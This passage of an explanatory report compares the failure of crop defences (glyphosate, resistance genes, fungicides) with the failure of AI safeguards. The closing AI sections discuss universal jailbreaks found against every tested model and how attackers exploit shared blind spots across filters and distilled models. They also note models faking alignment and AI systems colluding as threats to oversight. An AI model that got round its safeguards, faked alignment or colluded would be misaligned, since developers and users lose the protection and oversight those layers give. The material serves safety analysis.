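| Changed amino acids in EPSPS | Glyphosate that halves the enzyme's activity (micromolar) | Enzyme's top speed without glyphosate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 100% |
| One | 97 | 68% |
| Two | 3,500 | 10% |
| Three | 6,500 | 6% |

Monsanto's researchers were therefore partly right that an altered enzyme puts a plant at a disadvantage. Without glyphosate, plants with all three changes grew normally on their own but produced fewer flower heads when competing with ordinary plants. That disadvantage matters much less in a field where glyphosate has killed the ordinary plants.

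Other weeds keep glyphosate away from the enzyme. Resistant horseweed moved up to 85% of the herbicide into storage compartments in its cells within four hours, compared with 15% in susceptible plants. In some giant ragweed, the sprayed leaves die within about six hours and trap the herbicide, and the plant regrows from its buds. Crops with R genes do something similar on a smaller scale when infected cells die around a fungus. A laboratory search for altered versions of EPSPS would not find weeds like these.

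Palmer amaranth from Macon County resists glyphosate by making more of the EPSPS enzyme than a normal spray can block. These plants have 100 or more copies of the EPSPS gene, but the enzyme itself and the herbicide's movement through the plant are unchanged. Glyphosate at five times the usual rate controlled only 46% of them. Gaines and colleagues described the mechanism in 2010, and Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues call it the first known case of herbicide resistance caused by gene amplification, the repeated copying of a gene.

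*The unique genomic landscape surrounding the EPSPS gene* notes that copies of the gene are scattered throughout the genome. According to *Identification of Genetic Elements Associated with EPSPS Gene Amplification*, each copied stretch is at least 30,000 letters of DNA long, and the copies are so alike that the amplification was probably recent. *Analysis of multiple-herbicide resistant Amaranthus palmeri populations from Spain* reports that resistant plants in Spain have 13 to 123 copies and seem to descend from plants introduced from America.

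Extra copies of the EPSPS gene also allow resistance to build up gradually. *Fitness Cost Associated With Enhanced EPSPS Gene Copy Number and Glyphosate Resistance* found that in waterhemp, a close relative, each extra copy raised the glyphosate dose needed to kill half the plants by about 44 grams per hectare.

Bradshaw and colleagues did consider gene amplification. They cite papers on carrot and tobacco cells that survived glyphosate in the laboratory by making extra copies of the EPSPS gene. But they expected such results, which came from intense selection, to be rare on farms. Farmers then sprayed glyphosate over millions of hectares every year, exposing far more plants to it than any laboratory had.

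Part of the forecast was correct. Weeds rarely become resistant by breaking glyphosate down, although a grass called junglerice has done so. Relative to the area sprayed, resistance to glyphosate has also evolved more slowly than resistance to several other major herbicide groups. The researchers had good reason to expect resistance to be rare and slow to evolve, but they were wrong to infer that it would stay unlikely when farmers changed how they used the herbicide.

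### Mixing and rotating herbicides

The usual advice is to mix herbicides that kill weeds in different ways, for the same reason that breeders stack R genes. *From knowledge to action*, a review of resistance mechanisms, gives an example in which one plant in 100,000 resists each of two herbicides but only one in 10 billion resists both.

Field trials support using more than one herbicide. Researchers combined 25 years of data from 11 institutions on seven major weeds. Laboratory Equipment's *Study* reports that most of the weeds showed signs of adapting within two or three years. Control by glyphosate alone fell by as much as 31.6% per decade. When farmers added a herbicide that acts before weeds emerge, the largest loss for any species was 4.4%, according to AgriNews (2024).

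These figures measure the whole spray programme, so glyphosate itself may have lost just as much effectiveness in the plots where another herbicide made up for it. Resistance may not explain all of the decline. Velvetleaf and lambsquarters followed the same trend, although nobody has confirmed glyphosate resistance in either species. Changes in climate may also have contributed.

Rotating herbicides from year to year has weaker support. In a model of johnsongrass, described in *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles*, alternating two herbicides did not reduce the risk of resistance, and frequent switching favored plants that resisted both. Johnsongrass produces so many offspring that plants resistant to one herbicide could recover from the years when farmers used the other. Mixtures did slow resistance, but only if it carried a substantial cost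 for the weed. Rotation can still reduce the number of weeds. A seven-year field experiment on blackgrass found 59% fewer plants on average when farmers changed herbicides every year than when they kept using one. (In the British potato trials with fluazinam, mixing and alternating fungicides slowed resistance by similar amounts.)

Mixtures can fail when a single trait protects a weed from several chemicals. A plant that breaks down herbicides unusually fast may survive both halves of a mixture, in which case the odds of one in 10 billion don't apply. Comont, Lowe and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off*, found that mixtures can select for this general resistance. Glyphosate resistance rarely works this way, since most of the resistance mechanisms protect only against glyphosate. General resistance is a greater danger for the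 herbicides farmers mix with it.

### Dicamba and 2,4-D

Seed companies responded to resistant weeds by engineering crops to tolerate additional herbicides. Monsanto and BASF developed dicamba-tolerant crops about a decade ago, according to The New Lede's *US EPA reapproves the controversial herbicide dicamba*. Other varieties tolerate 2,4-D. Companies usually add the new traits to crops that already tolerate glyphosate, and American farmers used as much glyphosate in 2019 as in 2011.

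Adding the second herbicide this late loses much of the benefit of a mixture. The same happened in the Bt broccoli experiments when moths had already adapted to one toxin. At the same illustrative odds, with a million weed seedlings per hectare, one plant in every 10,000 hectares would resist both herbicides. If half the weeds already resist glyphosate, about five plants in every hectare would resist both.

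Some weeds could already survive the new partner herbicides before farmers widely adopted the stacked crops. The 2017 paper *Interaction of 2,4-D or Dicamba with Glufosinate* mentions waterhemp resistant to 2,4-D and kochia resistant to dicamba in Nebraska. In 2018 researchers found 2,4-D-resistant Palmer amaranth in a Kansas field that had grown sorghum for more than 45 years. *Predominance of Metabolic Resistance in a Six-Way-Resistant Palmer Amaranth (Amaranthus palmeri) Population* reports that the plants resisted six kinds of herbicide, mostly by breaking them down. Ordinary spraying had selected for this resistance without any 2,4-D-tolerant crop.

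Since then resistance has appeared in more places. Michigan confirmed 2,4-D resistance in waterhemp in 2024, and the next year growers sent in 14 waterhemp samples for testing, up from four, according to Michigan State University's *2026 Status of herbicide-resistant weeds in Michigan* (2026). That increase partly reflects greater concern. Worldwide, the number of species resistant to synthetic auxins rose by eight between 2015 and 2025, compared with 11 in the previous decade, so the new crops have not caused a surge in the count. But each species is counted only once, so the count would not show resistance spreading within waterhemp or Palmer amaranth.

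Dicamba's more immediate problem has been drift. In hot weather it can evaporate and damage crops and trees miles away. Federal courts struck down its approval for spraying over crops in 2020 and 2024, and Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* notes that farmers could not use it this way in 2025. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved this use again for two growing seasons, with lower application limits and restrictions in hot weather. The agency said cotton and soybean farmers needed dicamba against resistant weeds (Ahmed, 2026, *Trump administration re-approves twice-banned pesticide*).

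Glufosinate, which some engineered crops tolerate, had become the last dependable spray for many farmers whose waterhemp survived other herbicides. AgWeb's *End of an Era?* reports that Illinois now has confirmed populations of glufosinate-resistant waterhemp and that scientists suspect resistance in at least six other states.

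## What predicts how fast a defence fails

Glyphosate and the strobilurin fungicides each disable a single protein, but glyphosate had been on sale for 22 years before anyone confirmed a resistant weed, while strobilurins lasted two years against wheat powdery mildew. Resistance (R) genes vary just as much in how long they last. McDonald and Linde proposed in 2002 that the life of an R gene depends mostly on the pathogen's evolutionary potential (its population's capacity to adapt) and less on the gene itself. They judged this potential from five evolutionary forces.

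### The five forces

Mutation produces the virulent strains. Mutation rates are usually low, but they can be higher in pathogens with active transposons (mobile pieces of DNA). Breeders can do very little about mutation.

Population size determines how many mutants exist and whether they survive. The relevant measure is the effective population size, which counts only the individuals that pass on their genes. If most of a population dies every winter, or whenever farmers rotate crops, many rare mutants disappear by chance. McLaughlin and colleagues describe a possible example from apple orchards. Where growers shredded leaves as well as spraying, the scab fungus stayed almost as sensitive to one group of fungicides as populations never exposed to it.

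Movement carries mutants to new fields. McDonald and Linde consider asexual spores more dangerous than sexual ones when they spread, because each carries a set of genes that has already worked well together. Burdon, Barrett and colleagues (2014) point out in *Guiding deployment of resistance in cereals using evolutionary principles* that short distances matter too. A spore that lands back on the plant it came from can already infect it, so selection there favours greater aggressiveness, while spores that reach other varieties encounter new R genes.

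How a pathogen reproduces determines how easily it can combine virulences. McDonald and Linde consider pathogens that reproduce both sexually and asexually the riskiest, because they can combine virulences through sexual reproduction and then copy the combination asexually.

How fast selection multiplies the mutants depends on how much of the crop carries the gene. Selection is the force people can change most easily. *Antifungal alternation can be beneficial for durability*, a laboratory study of the fungus that causes septoria leaf blotch of wheat, compared continuous and alternating exposure to three fungicides. Populations under continuous exposure became resistant after three to six cycles, depending on the fungicide. Some populations under alternation had not become resistant after 12 cycles. However, alternation could also favour strains with general resistance.

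### Scores and breeding advice

McDonald and Linde give a pathogen 1 to 3 points each for movement, reproduction and effective population size. For reproduction, asexual pathogens get 1 point, purely sexual ones get 2 and those that do both get 3. The total runs from 3 to 9. They left selection out because they assumed it is strong wherever farmers grow uniform crops. When they compared real pathogens, they added 1 or 2 points for mutation:

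| Disease | Movement | Reproduction | Population | Mutation | Total | Typical years until R genes failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powdery mildew of wheat and barley | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 4–6 |
| Rice blast | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 1–3 |
| Wheat stem rust, asexual populations | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4–6 |
| Bacterial spot of tomato and pepper | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1–3 |
| Soybean root and stem rot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10–12 |
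| Root-knot nematode of tomato | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1–3 |
| Fusarium wilt of tomato | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | more than 15 |

The powdery mildews are the standard high-risk example. Their spores travel far on the wind, they mate every year and then multiply asexually, and overlapping winter and spring crops keep their populations large. The standard low-risk example is Fusarium wilt, caused by a fungus that lives in the soil and reproduces only asexually, so a virulent mutant does not easily spread beyond the field where it arose.

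McDonald and Linde expect a single R gene to last against asexual pathogens that move little, such as fusarium wilts. For asexual pathogens that travel far, they recommend stacks of R genes, because one lineage has to collect all the mutations needed to overcome the stack. Pathogens that regularly reproduce sexually can combine mutations from different lineages, which removes much of that advantage, so McDonald and Linde prefer partial resistance against them. If breeders have no partial resistance, they can rotate R genes between regions or years, and they should add variety mixtures if the pathogen also travels far. Even partial resistance will need regular renewal against sexual pathogens that travel far.

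The potato variety Pentland Dell fits this advice poorly, because its stack of resistance genes failed while European late blight was still an asexual clone. The score leaves out how far the pathogen had already adapted to earlier varieties. McDonald and Linde also recommend stacks against rice blast, even though its avirulence genes mutate readily.

### Whether the scores predict anything

Three of the diseases in the table score 7, yet the typical time for resistance to fail ranges from under three years to more than ten. McDonald and Linde's test on 34 combinations of crop and pathogen also gave mixed results. They ranked the pathogens by each score and by how quickly R genes had failed, then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The agreement was 0.36 for mutation and 0.26 for both movement and population size. For reproduction it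 was −0.32, so pathogens with the supposedly riskier reproductive systems tended to take longer to defeat R genes.

Adding the mutation and movement scores gave a correlation of 0.35, which rose to 0.46 when they removed the root-knot nematode. Squaring 0.46 gives about 0.21, so even the better figure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. It is also flattering, because they picked the two forces after seeing the results and removed the case that fitted worst. (They had a reason for removing the nematode, since contaminated soil and machinery may move it further than its score assumes.)

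A deeper weakness of the test is that much of the evidence was already known when McDonald and Linde set the scores. Rusts and powdery mildews were notorious for defeating R genes, and anyone listing dangerous traits in 2002 would have had them in mind. The figures for years to failure also leave out every R gene that stayed effective, so the test could not show whether the scores separate lasting genes from short-lived ones. McDonald and Linde called their analysis preliminary and asked for more cases.

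Better evidence comes from comparing how long one gene lasted against different populations of the same fungus. The leaf rust gene *Lr13* failed within a few years in North America, South America, Europe and South Africa, but worked for more than 20 years in Australia, where the fungus has fewer races. The gene was the same, so something about the fungus population probably matters, although the area planted and the other genes in the wheat could also have differed.

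García-Arenal and McDonald (2003), in *An Analysis of the Durability of Resistance to Plant Viruses*, applied a similar score to 29 viruses in 35 combinations of virus and crop. They counted resistance as durable if no virus had broken it or if it had worked for at least 25 years. By that standard, 37 of the 50 resistances were durable, a much better record than R genes have against fungi. The six combinations in which every resistance had failed had an average score of 7.5, while the other groups averaged between 6.2 and 6.5.

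That difference was statistically significant but too small to be much help to a breeder dealing with one virus. Turnip mosaic virus has the maximum score of 9, yet resistance to it has lasted in both lettuce and oilseed rape. The researchers again scored viruses whose record against resistant crops they could look up.

Such a score misses differences between resistance genes. Tomato mosaic virus scores 6 whichever tomato gene it faces. British glasshouse growers started using the gene *Tm-1* in 1966, and by 1968 the virus had overcome it through a change to one letter of its genetic code. The next gene, *Tm-2*, also failed quickly, to strains with two changed amino acids. Two changed amino acids were enough to overcome *Tm-2²* as well, but that gene lasted longer because those strains multiplied poorly and never became common.

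Janzac, Fabre and colleagues (2009) predicted durability from how harmful it is for a virus to change the protein that an R gene detects. Some genetic changes alter a protein and others are silent. If a viral protein has accumulated few altering changes relative to silent ones, selection has probably been removing them, and it should be hard for the virus to escape an R gene by changing that protein. In *Constraints on evolution of virus avirulence factors predict the durability*, they measured the ratio of altering to silent changes for 20 pairs of virus and R gene. R genes lasted longer when they detected proteins with lower ratios. García-Arenal and McDonald's score did not predict durability in this smaller set.

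One advantage of this ratio is that breeders could measure it before they release a variety. But when Janzac and colleagues tested their model by sorting genes into three classes of durability, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That is about 9 right out of 20, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The ratio also can't distinguish between two R genes that detect the same protein.

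### Predicting resistance to fungicides

European Union regulators require an assessment of resistance risk before they approve a fungicide (Grimmer, 2023, *Fungicide resistance risk assessment*). The usual method multiplies scores for the fungicide, the pathogen and the way farmers use the product. Grimmer, van den Bosch and colleagues (2013) found in *Evaluation of a matrix to calculate fungicide resistance risk* that this method explained only 25.8% of the variation among single-site fungicides. It did better across all fungicides, probably because it is easy to predict that multi-site products will last longer. The method also relies on past experience with similar products, so it cannot score a fungicide that works in a new way.

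In *Fungicide resistance risk assessment based on traits associated with the rate*, Grimmer, van den Bosch and colleagues (2015) then looked for traits of pathogens, fungicides and farming systems that go with fast or slow resistance. They tested only traits that had a plausible mechanism, which reduces the risk of finding patterns by chance. Their model explained 61% of the variation in the time before resistance appeared, and it can also score the resistance risk of new modes of action.

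This is the best result of any of these methods, and it makes sense that a model does better when it includes the defence and the farm as well as the pathogen. The model still leaves 39% of the variation unexplained, and it describes fungicides for which it was already known whether resistance had developed. Correctly ranking the next ten products would be a harder test.

### Looking for virulent strains before planting

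Instead of relying on general theory, breeders can also check whether strains that defeat a gene already exist. *Population genomics and molecular epidemiology of wheat powdery mildew in Europe* reports that variants able to partly escape the wheat gene *Pm17* were already present in Europe when breeders deployed it. Breeders could have predicted the gene's rapid failure by surveying the mildew population first.

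The researchers then tried this on *Pm3e*, a gene that breeders had not yet used. Wheat with *Pm3e* had been immune to mildew for nine seasons at a Swiss trial site, but seven of the European isolates they tested, or 5%, were at least partly virulent on it, and three of those had overcome it completely.

A survey cannot find a mutation that has not happened yet or a strain from another continent. Of the 27 virus resistances for which García-Arenal and McDonald had the information, 13 could be overcome by a strain that was not closely related to the strains the gene stopped. Sometimes it was a different species, as with the new virus that later overcame *Tm-2²*.

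Laboratory selection can produce mutants that a survey would not find, but it also tends to produce mutants that are unimportant in practice. *Assessing the predictability of fungicide resistance evolution through in vitro selection* notes that experiments with benzimidazoles produced a range of mutations in the fungicides' target, only some of which have mattered in the field.

### The cases compared

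| Defence | Changes that defeated it | Area covered | Years to failure | How it failed | What restored control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sr31*, wheat | unknown | more than 300 varieties worldwide | about 30 | suddenly, in some regions | other R genes, partly |
| *Yr15*, wheat | probably one | over half of UK wheat | about 30 | suddenly | fungicides, other resistance |
| *R1*, *R2* and *R3* in Pentland Dell potatoes | at least three | no figure | 4–6 | suddenly | fungicides |
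| *Tm-1*, tomato | one | no figure | 2 | suddenly | eventually *Tm-2²* |
| *Tm-2²*, tomato | several, in a new virus | about 80% of Spanish fresh-market varieties | 40–60 | suddenly | nothing fully |
| *mlo*, barley | none fully | nearly all new Czech spring barleys | none in 47 | not yet | not needed |
| *Lr34*, wheat | none known | no figure | none in about 100 | not yet | not needed |
| Partial resistance in Bronner vines | unknown | small | eroding within 13 | gradually | still about 90% effective |
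| Partial resistance to curly top virus, sugar beet | unknown | over 100,000 acres by 1935 | about 25 | gradually | new resistant varieties |
| Strobilurins, wheat powdery mildew | one | no figure | 2 | suddenly | other fungicides |
| CAA fungicides, late blight | one | no figure | about 30 | suddenly | mixing and alternating, mostly |
| Glyphosate, weeds | one, or extra gene copies | 179 million hectares of tolerant crops in 2014 | 22 | gradually, species by species | other herbicides, partly |
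| *Pc-2*, Victoria oats | none in the rust | oats in 20 states | no figure | suddenly, to another disease | oats without the gene |
| Texas cytoplasm, maize (not a defence) | not applicable | about 80–90% of US maize | under 10 | suddenly | normal cytoplasm |

The years are approximate. Some count from a product's release to the first resistant strain and others to the first serious losses. García-Arenal and McDonald date *Tm-2²* to the mid-1970s, which would mean it lasted about 40 years before the new virus, not the 60 given in later accounts. *Durable Resistance to Crop Pathogens* points out that "effective", "prolonged" and "widespread" in the usual definition of durable resistance are all open to interpretation, so disagreements like this are hard to avoid. The cases are also not a representative sample, because they include the best-known failures and successes.

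The number of genetic changes needed for resistance is a poor guide on its own. Strobilurins and CAAs each failed after a change in one DNA letter, but strobilurins lasted about 2 years and CAAs about 30. Hawkins (2023), in *Fungicide resistance*, gives a better account, in which the risk depends on how easily a pathogen can reach a resistant form and how well that form survives. For instance, the CAA mutation is recessive, which makes the resistant form harder to reach.

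A defence can also start failing when it is planted on only a small area. Grapevine mildew adapted to varieties that covered a tiny share of vineyards, and late blight is overcoming R genes found in less than 1% of Dutch potatoes. Planted area is a much better guide to how much damage a failure will do. The loss of *Yr15* mattered because the gene protected half of Britain's wheat.

Complete defences usually failed suddenly and partial ones gradually. Beet growers had decades to respond as curly top worsened, and virus strains that counted as severe in 1950 counted as mild by 1970. Sudden failures did the least damage where farmers had an alternative ready, such as a fungicide or another kind of seed, but Ethiopia's growers of Digalu wheat had no other seed ready.

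### Adaptation and shared weakness

The rusts, late blight and glyphosate-resistant weeds adapted to a defence aimed at them, whereas Victoria oats and Texas maize had a trait that made them vulnerable to a disease it was not meant to stop. The easiest way to tell these cases apart is to look at plants without the trait. Wheat without *Sr31* does no better against Ug99 than wheat with it, because the gene has stopped helping. Maize without Texas cytoplasm stayed healthy in 1970 while surrounding fields of Texas maize died.

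Selection played a part in both kinds of failure, since wide planting of Texas maize multiplied the strain that could exploit it, but the remedies differ. To counter adaptation, farmers can reduce the number of mutants and the advantage they gain, by stacking genes, adding partial resistance, or changing what they plant and spray. Resting a defence may also help. *Spatio‐temporal connectivity and host resistance influence evolutionary and epidemiological dynamics* reports an experiment with blackleg of oilseed rape in which the fungus became better at overcoming the R genes in its host, while selection worked against virulences it didn't need.

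These predictors would not have saved Victoria oats. The evolutionary potential score estimates how quickly a pathogen will escape a defence, and McDonald and Linde give crown rust of oats a fairly high 8 to 10. Even a perfect forecast for crown rust would have missed *Cochliobolus victoriae*, a different fungus that benefited from the oats' rust-resistance gene.

Tests against other diseases can reveal some shared weaknesses, but not those that only an unknown pathogen can exploit. The remaining protection against those is to grow part of the crop without the trait. This also helps against adaptation, because it reduces the advantage of virulence. Seed companies would have needed more labour to avoid Texas cytoplasm, whereas farmers who leave out an R gene that still works have to accept more disease or spray more.

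## How AI safeguards fail singly and together

AI developers usually protect a system with several safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Input and output filters, often separate AI models, check users' messages and the model's answers before users see them. Developers also monitor conversations for misuse so they can ban users and fix weaknesses. Alignment training is meant to keep the model from causing harm that nobody asked for. Researchers have measured how long safeguards against misuse withstand attacks by experts, but they know much less about how often two safeguards fail at the same time.

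### The time it takes to defeat a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks leading models and records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported finding one for every system it had tested. Under attack, the models answered forbidden requests about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

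The attacks have become harder to find, at least for some systems. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model with an attack that was already public, and over 7 hours to defeat the second, which required a new attack. The institute credits extra layers of protection, including new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses.

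This comparison is a thin basis for a trend. The institute does not name the two models, and if they came from different companies, some of the difference may reflect the developer rather than progress over time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gives times that show how large such differences can be:

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
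| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Developer, latest models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Kind of request | 10 minutes (other harmful content) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

Developers have put most effort into preventing biological misuse, and that protection doesn't extend to every other kind of misuse. The institute found models that answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to defeat, according to Davies, and their developers cannot fix copies people already have.

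More capable models are not automatically safer. In data from a public attack competition, general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more.

Finding an attack takes seven hours only the first time. Anyone who learns of it afterwards can use it much faster until the developer fixes the weakness. But a novice would probably need far longer than an expert to find it, and a forbidden answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The institute expects safeguards to delay misuse rather than prevent it completely, giving society time to prepare. Its figures cover only models released by October 2025, so they don't show how well the newest systems resist attacks.

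### What two filters miss together

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe their approach as defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the appeal with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times, but if they always fail together, that rises to one time in ten, the same as for a single technique.

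Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose two filters each miss 1 harmful request in 100. The result depends on how many of one filter's misses the other also misses:

| Share of each filter's misses that the other also misses | Requests that get past both |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

When the second filter misses half of the harmful requests that the first one misses, adding it only halves the number that get through. The calculation for stacked resistance genes in potatoes also depends on the genes failing independently.

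Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which comes from earlier work on software faults:

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two filters tend to miss the same requests. In the example with half the misses shared, the product is 0.0001 and the covariance is 0.0049, so almost all the joint misses come from the covariance.

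Filters can overlap this much without sharing code or data. Suppose 1 harmful request in 50 is hard to recognise, and each filter independently misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each filter then misses 1 request in 100, and both miss 1 in 200. With a third filter of the same kind, all three miss 1 in 400. If the three filters had the same individual miss rate but were fully independent, all three would miss only 1 in a million. An attacker who looks for hard cases would get past the filters more often than these rates suggest.

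Ghanem adds that buying filters from two different companies doesn't guarantee independence, because the companies may have trained them on much the same public data. The UK institute's times don't show how much layers overlap in real systems, because they measure how long a whole system resists attack.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment, repeated with AI

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced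 most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometry.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases and went on to the million random ones:

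| Language | Programs | Cases where two or more should fail if independent | Cases where two or more did fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |

All the programs together had only 429 such cases, so the programs in each language must have failed on nearly the same ones. Changing the language did very little to make the failures independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

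Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. But one very bad program caused more than half of all failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times, so most of the apparent gain came from outvoting that program. Every Codex program that passed the entry test had no failures, so a user who had chosen Codex would have gained nothing from voting.

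Ron and colleagues used only one specification, but a broader study found a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models varied more than programs from the same model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

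### Models that make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when developers use one AI model to check another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If the actual figure is 91%, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, their similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The paper refines this measure by treating two different wrong answers as disagreement and including each model's confidence.

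Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because the similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

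In one case, a judge from the Qwen family rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model answered 51% correctly, against the Qwen model's 41%. A judge from another company may therefore still be biased if it resembles one of the models it is judging.

Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. If that continues, AI oversight will get worse at catching errors as people come to depend on it more. However, the judges they used date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for newer systems.

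Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this similarity is real. Even unrelated models tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. When the researchers accounted for each question's difficulty, the similarity among 72 models on one benchmark shrank greatly, and for some pairs it reversed.

But they had to estimate difficulty from how the models performed. If every model has the same blind spot, this method treats the affected questions as hard and hides the shared weakness. OpenAI's models looked almost unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but similar after they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data cannot yet show which explanation is right.

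When a harmful request gets past two filters, the remedy may depend on why both missed it. If the filters share a blind spot because of their training, a filter trained on different data could help. If the request is hard for any model to recognise, the company may need a check that doesn't rely on a model.

### How many attacks it takes to defeat many models

Models that make similar mistakes on exam questions may still take different attacks to defeat. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, therefore measure shared vulnerability directly. They find the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, then divide it by the number of models in the group. If one attack defeats 17 models in a group of 20, the score for 85% of the group is 1/20, or 0.05. If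 it takes 17 different attacks to defeat 17 models, the score is 17/20, or 0.85.

The researchers first tested groups of small models that read handwritten digits. It took more attacks to defeat groups with more varied designs and training. The researchers then trained 20 varied models on 240,000 images labelled by a single "teacher" model. After this training, it took fewer attacks to defeat 85% of the group, although the success rate of attacks on individual models changed little. A developer who tested each model separately would have missed the new shared weakness.

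Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is common among language models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate that groups distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or from a Claude Opus model scored lower than the groups they were derived from. Models from different developers may inherit a weakness from the same teacher model, much as varied maize hybrids shared Texas cytoplasm.

These tests assume that the attacker can see inside the models, which is realistic for open-weight models but usually not for commercial ones. The search method may also miss the most efficient set of attacks, in which case the models are easier to defeat as a group than the scores suggest. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue from theory that adding AI agents cannot dilute the risk from a fault in a model they all share.

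### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai asked a similar question about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. They considered seven techniques. Three are fairly cheap and fit the way companies already train models:

- training on human ratings of the model's answers
- training on ratings from another AI
- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model

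The other four are debate, representation engineering, iterated amplification and Scientist AI. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, people split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and use the results to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that answers questions without pursuing goals.

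The table shows which techniques Dung and Mai think each condition could defeat, leaving out ratings they marked as unclear:

| Condition | Techniques at risk |
|---|---|
| Very large or sudden gains in ability | human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| The model pretends to be aligned from early in training | human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
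| Training on one narrow bad behaviour causes broader bad behaviour | human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | all except Scientist AI |
| Developers will not accept the cost | iterated amplification, Scientist AI |

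The three cheap techniques share five of these weaknesses, so combining them may add much less safety than their number suggests. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, two techniques whose weaknesses mostly differ. But both are at risk if good behaviour in training doesn't continue outside it, and the researchers knew of no leading model trained with debate.

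These ratings are judgements, and some are uncertain. For instance, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although their summary table lists it as prone to neither. Two techniques at risk under the same condition will not necessarily fail together. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which might catch a failure that none of the seven techniques prevents.

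### The defence of using one algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people worry too much about many organisations using the same algorithm, and they warn against relying on "a quick analogy with agriculture". Their main example is hiring, not security. Critics fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, anyone it ranks poorly will be shut out of work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so the same number of people end up without one. A candidate who comes second at the first firm may come first at the next, because the winner has taken the first job.

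That reply does not apply to security. Hiring one candidate leaves fewer jobs for the others, but an attack that defeats one copy of a filter can then defeat every other copy.

In response to another objection, Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms can make better decisions than one of similar quality, because each uses different information. But they reply that an organisation could combine the algorithms into one system that does at least as well, and that everyone could then use it. Layered safeguards already work somewhat like this. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether combining algorithms is practical in hiring, and for safeguards the benefit would still depend on how much the layers' failures overlap.

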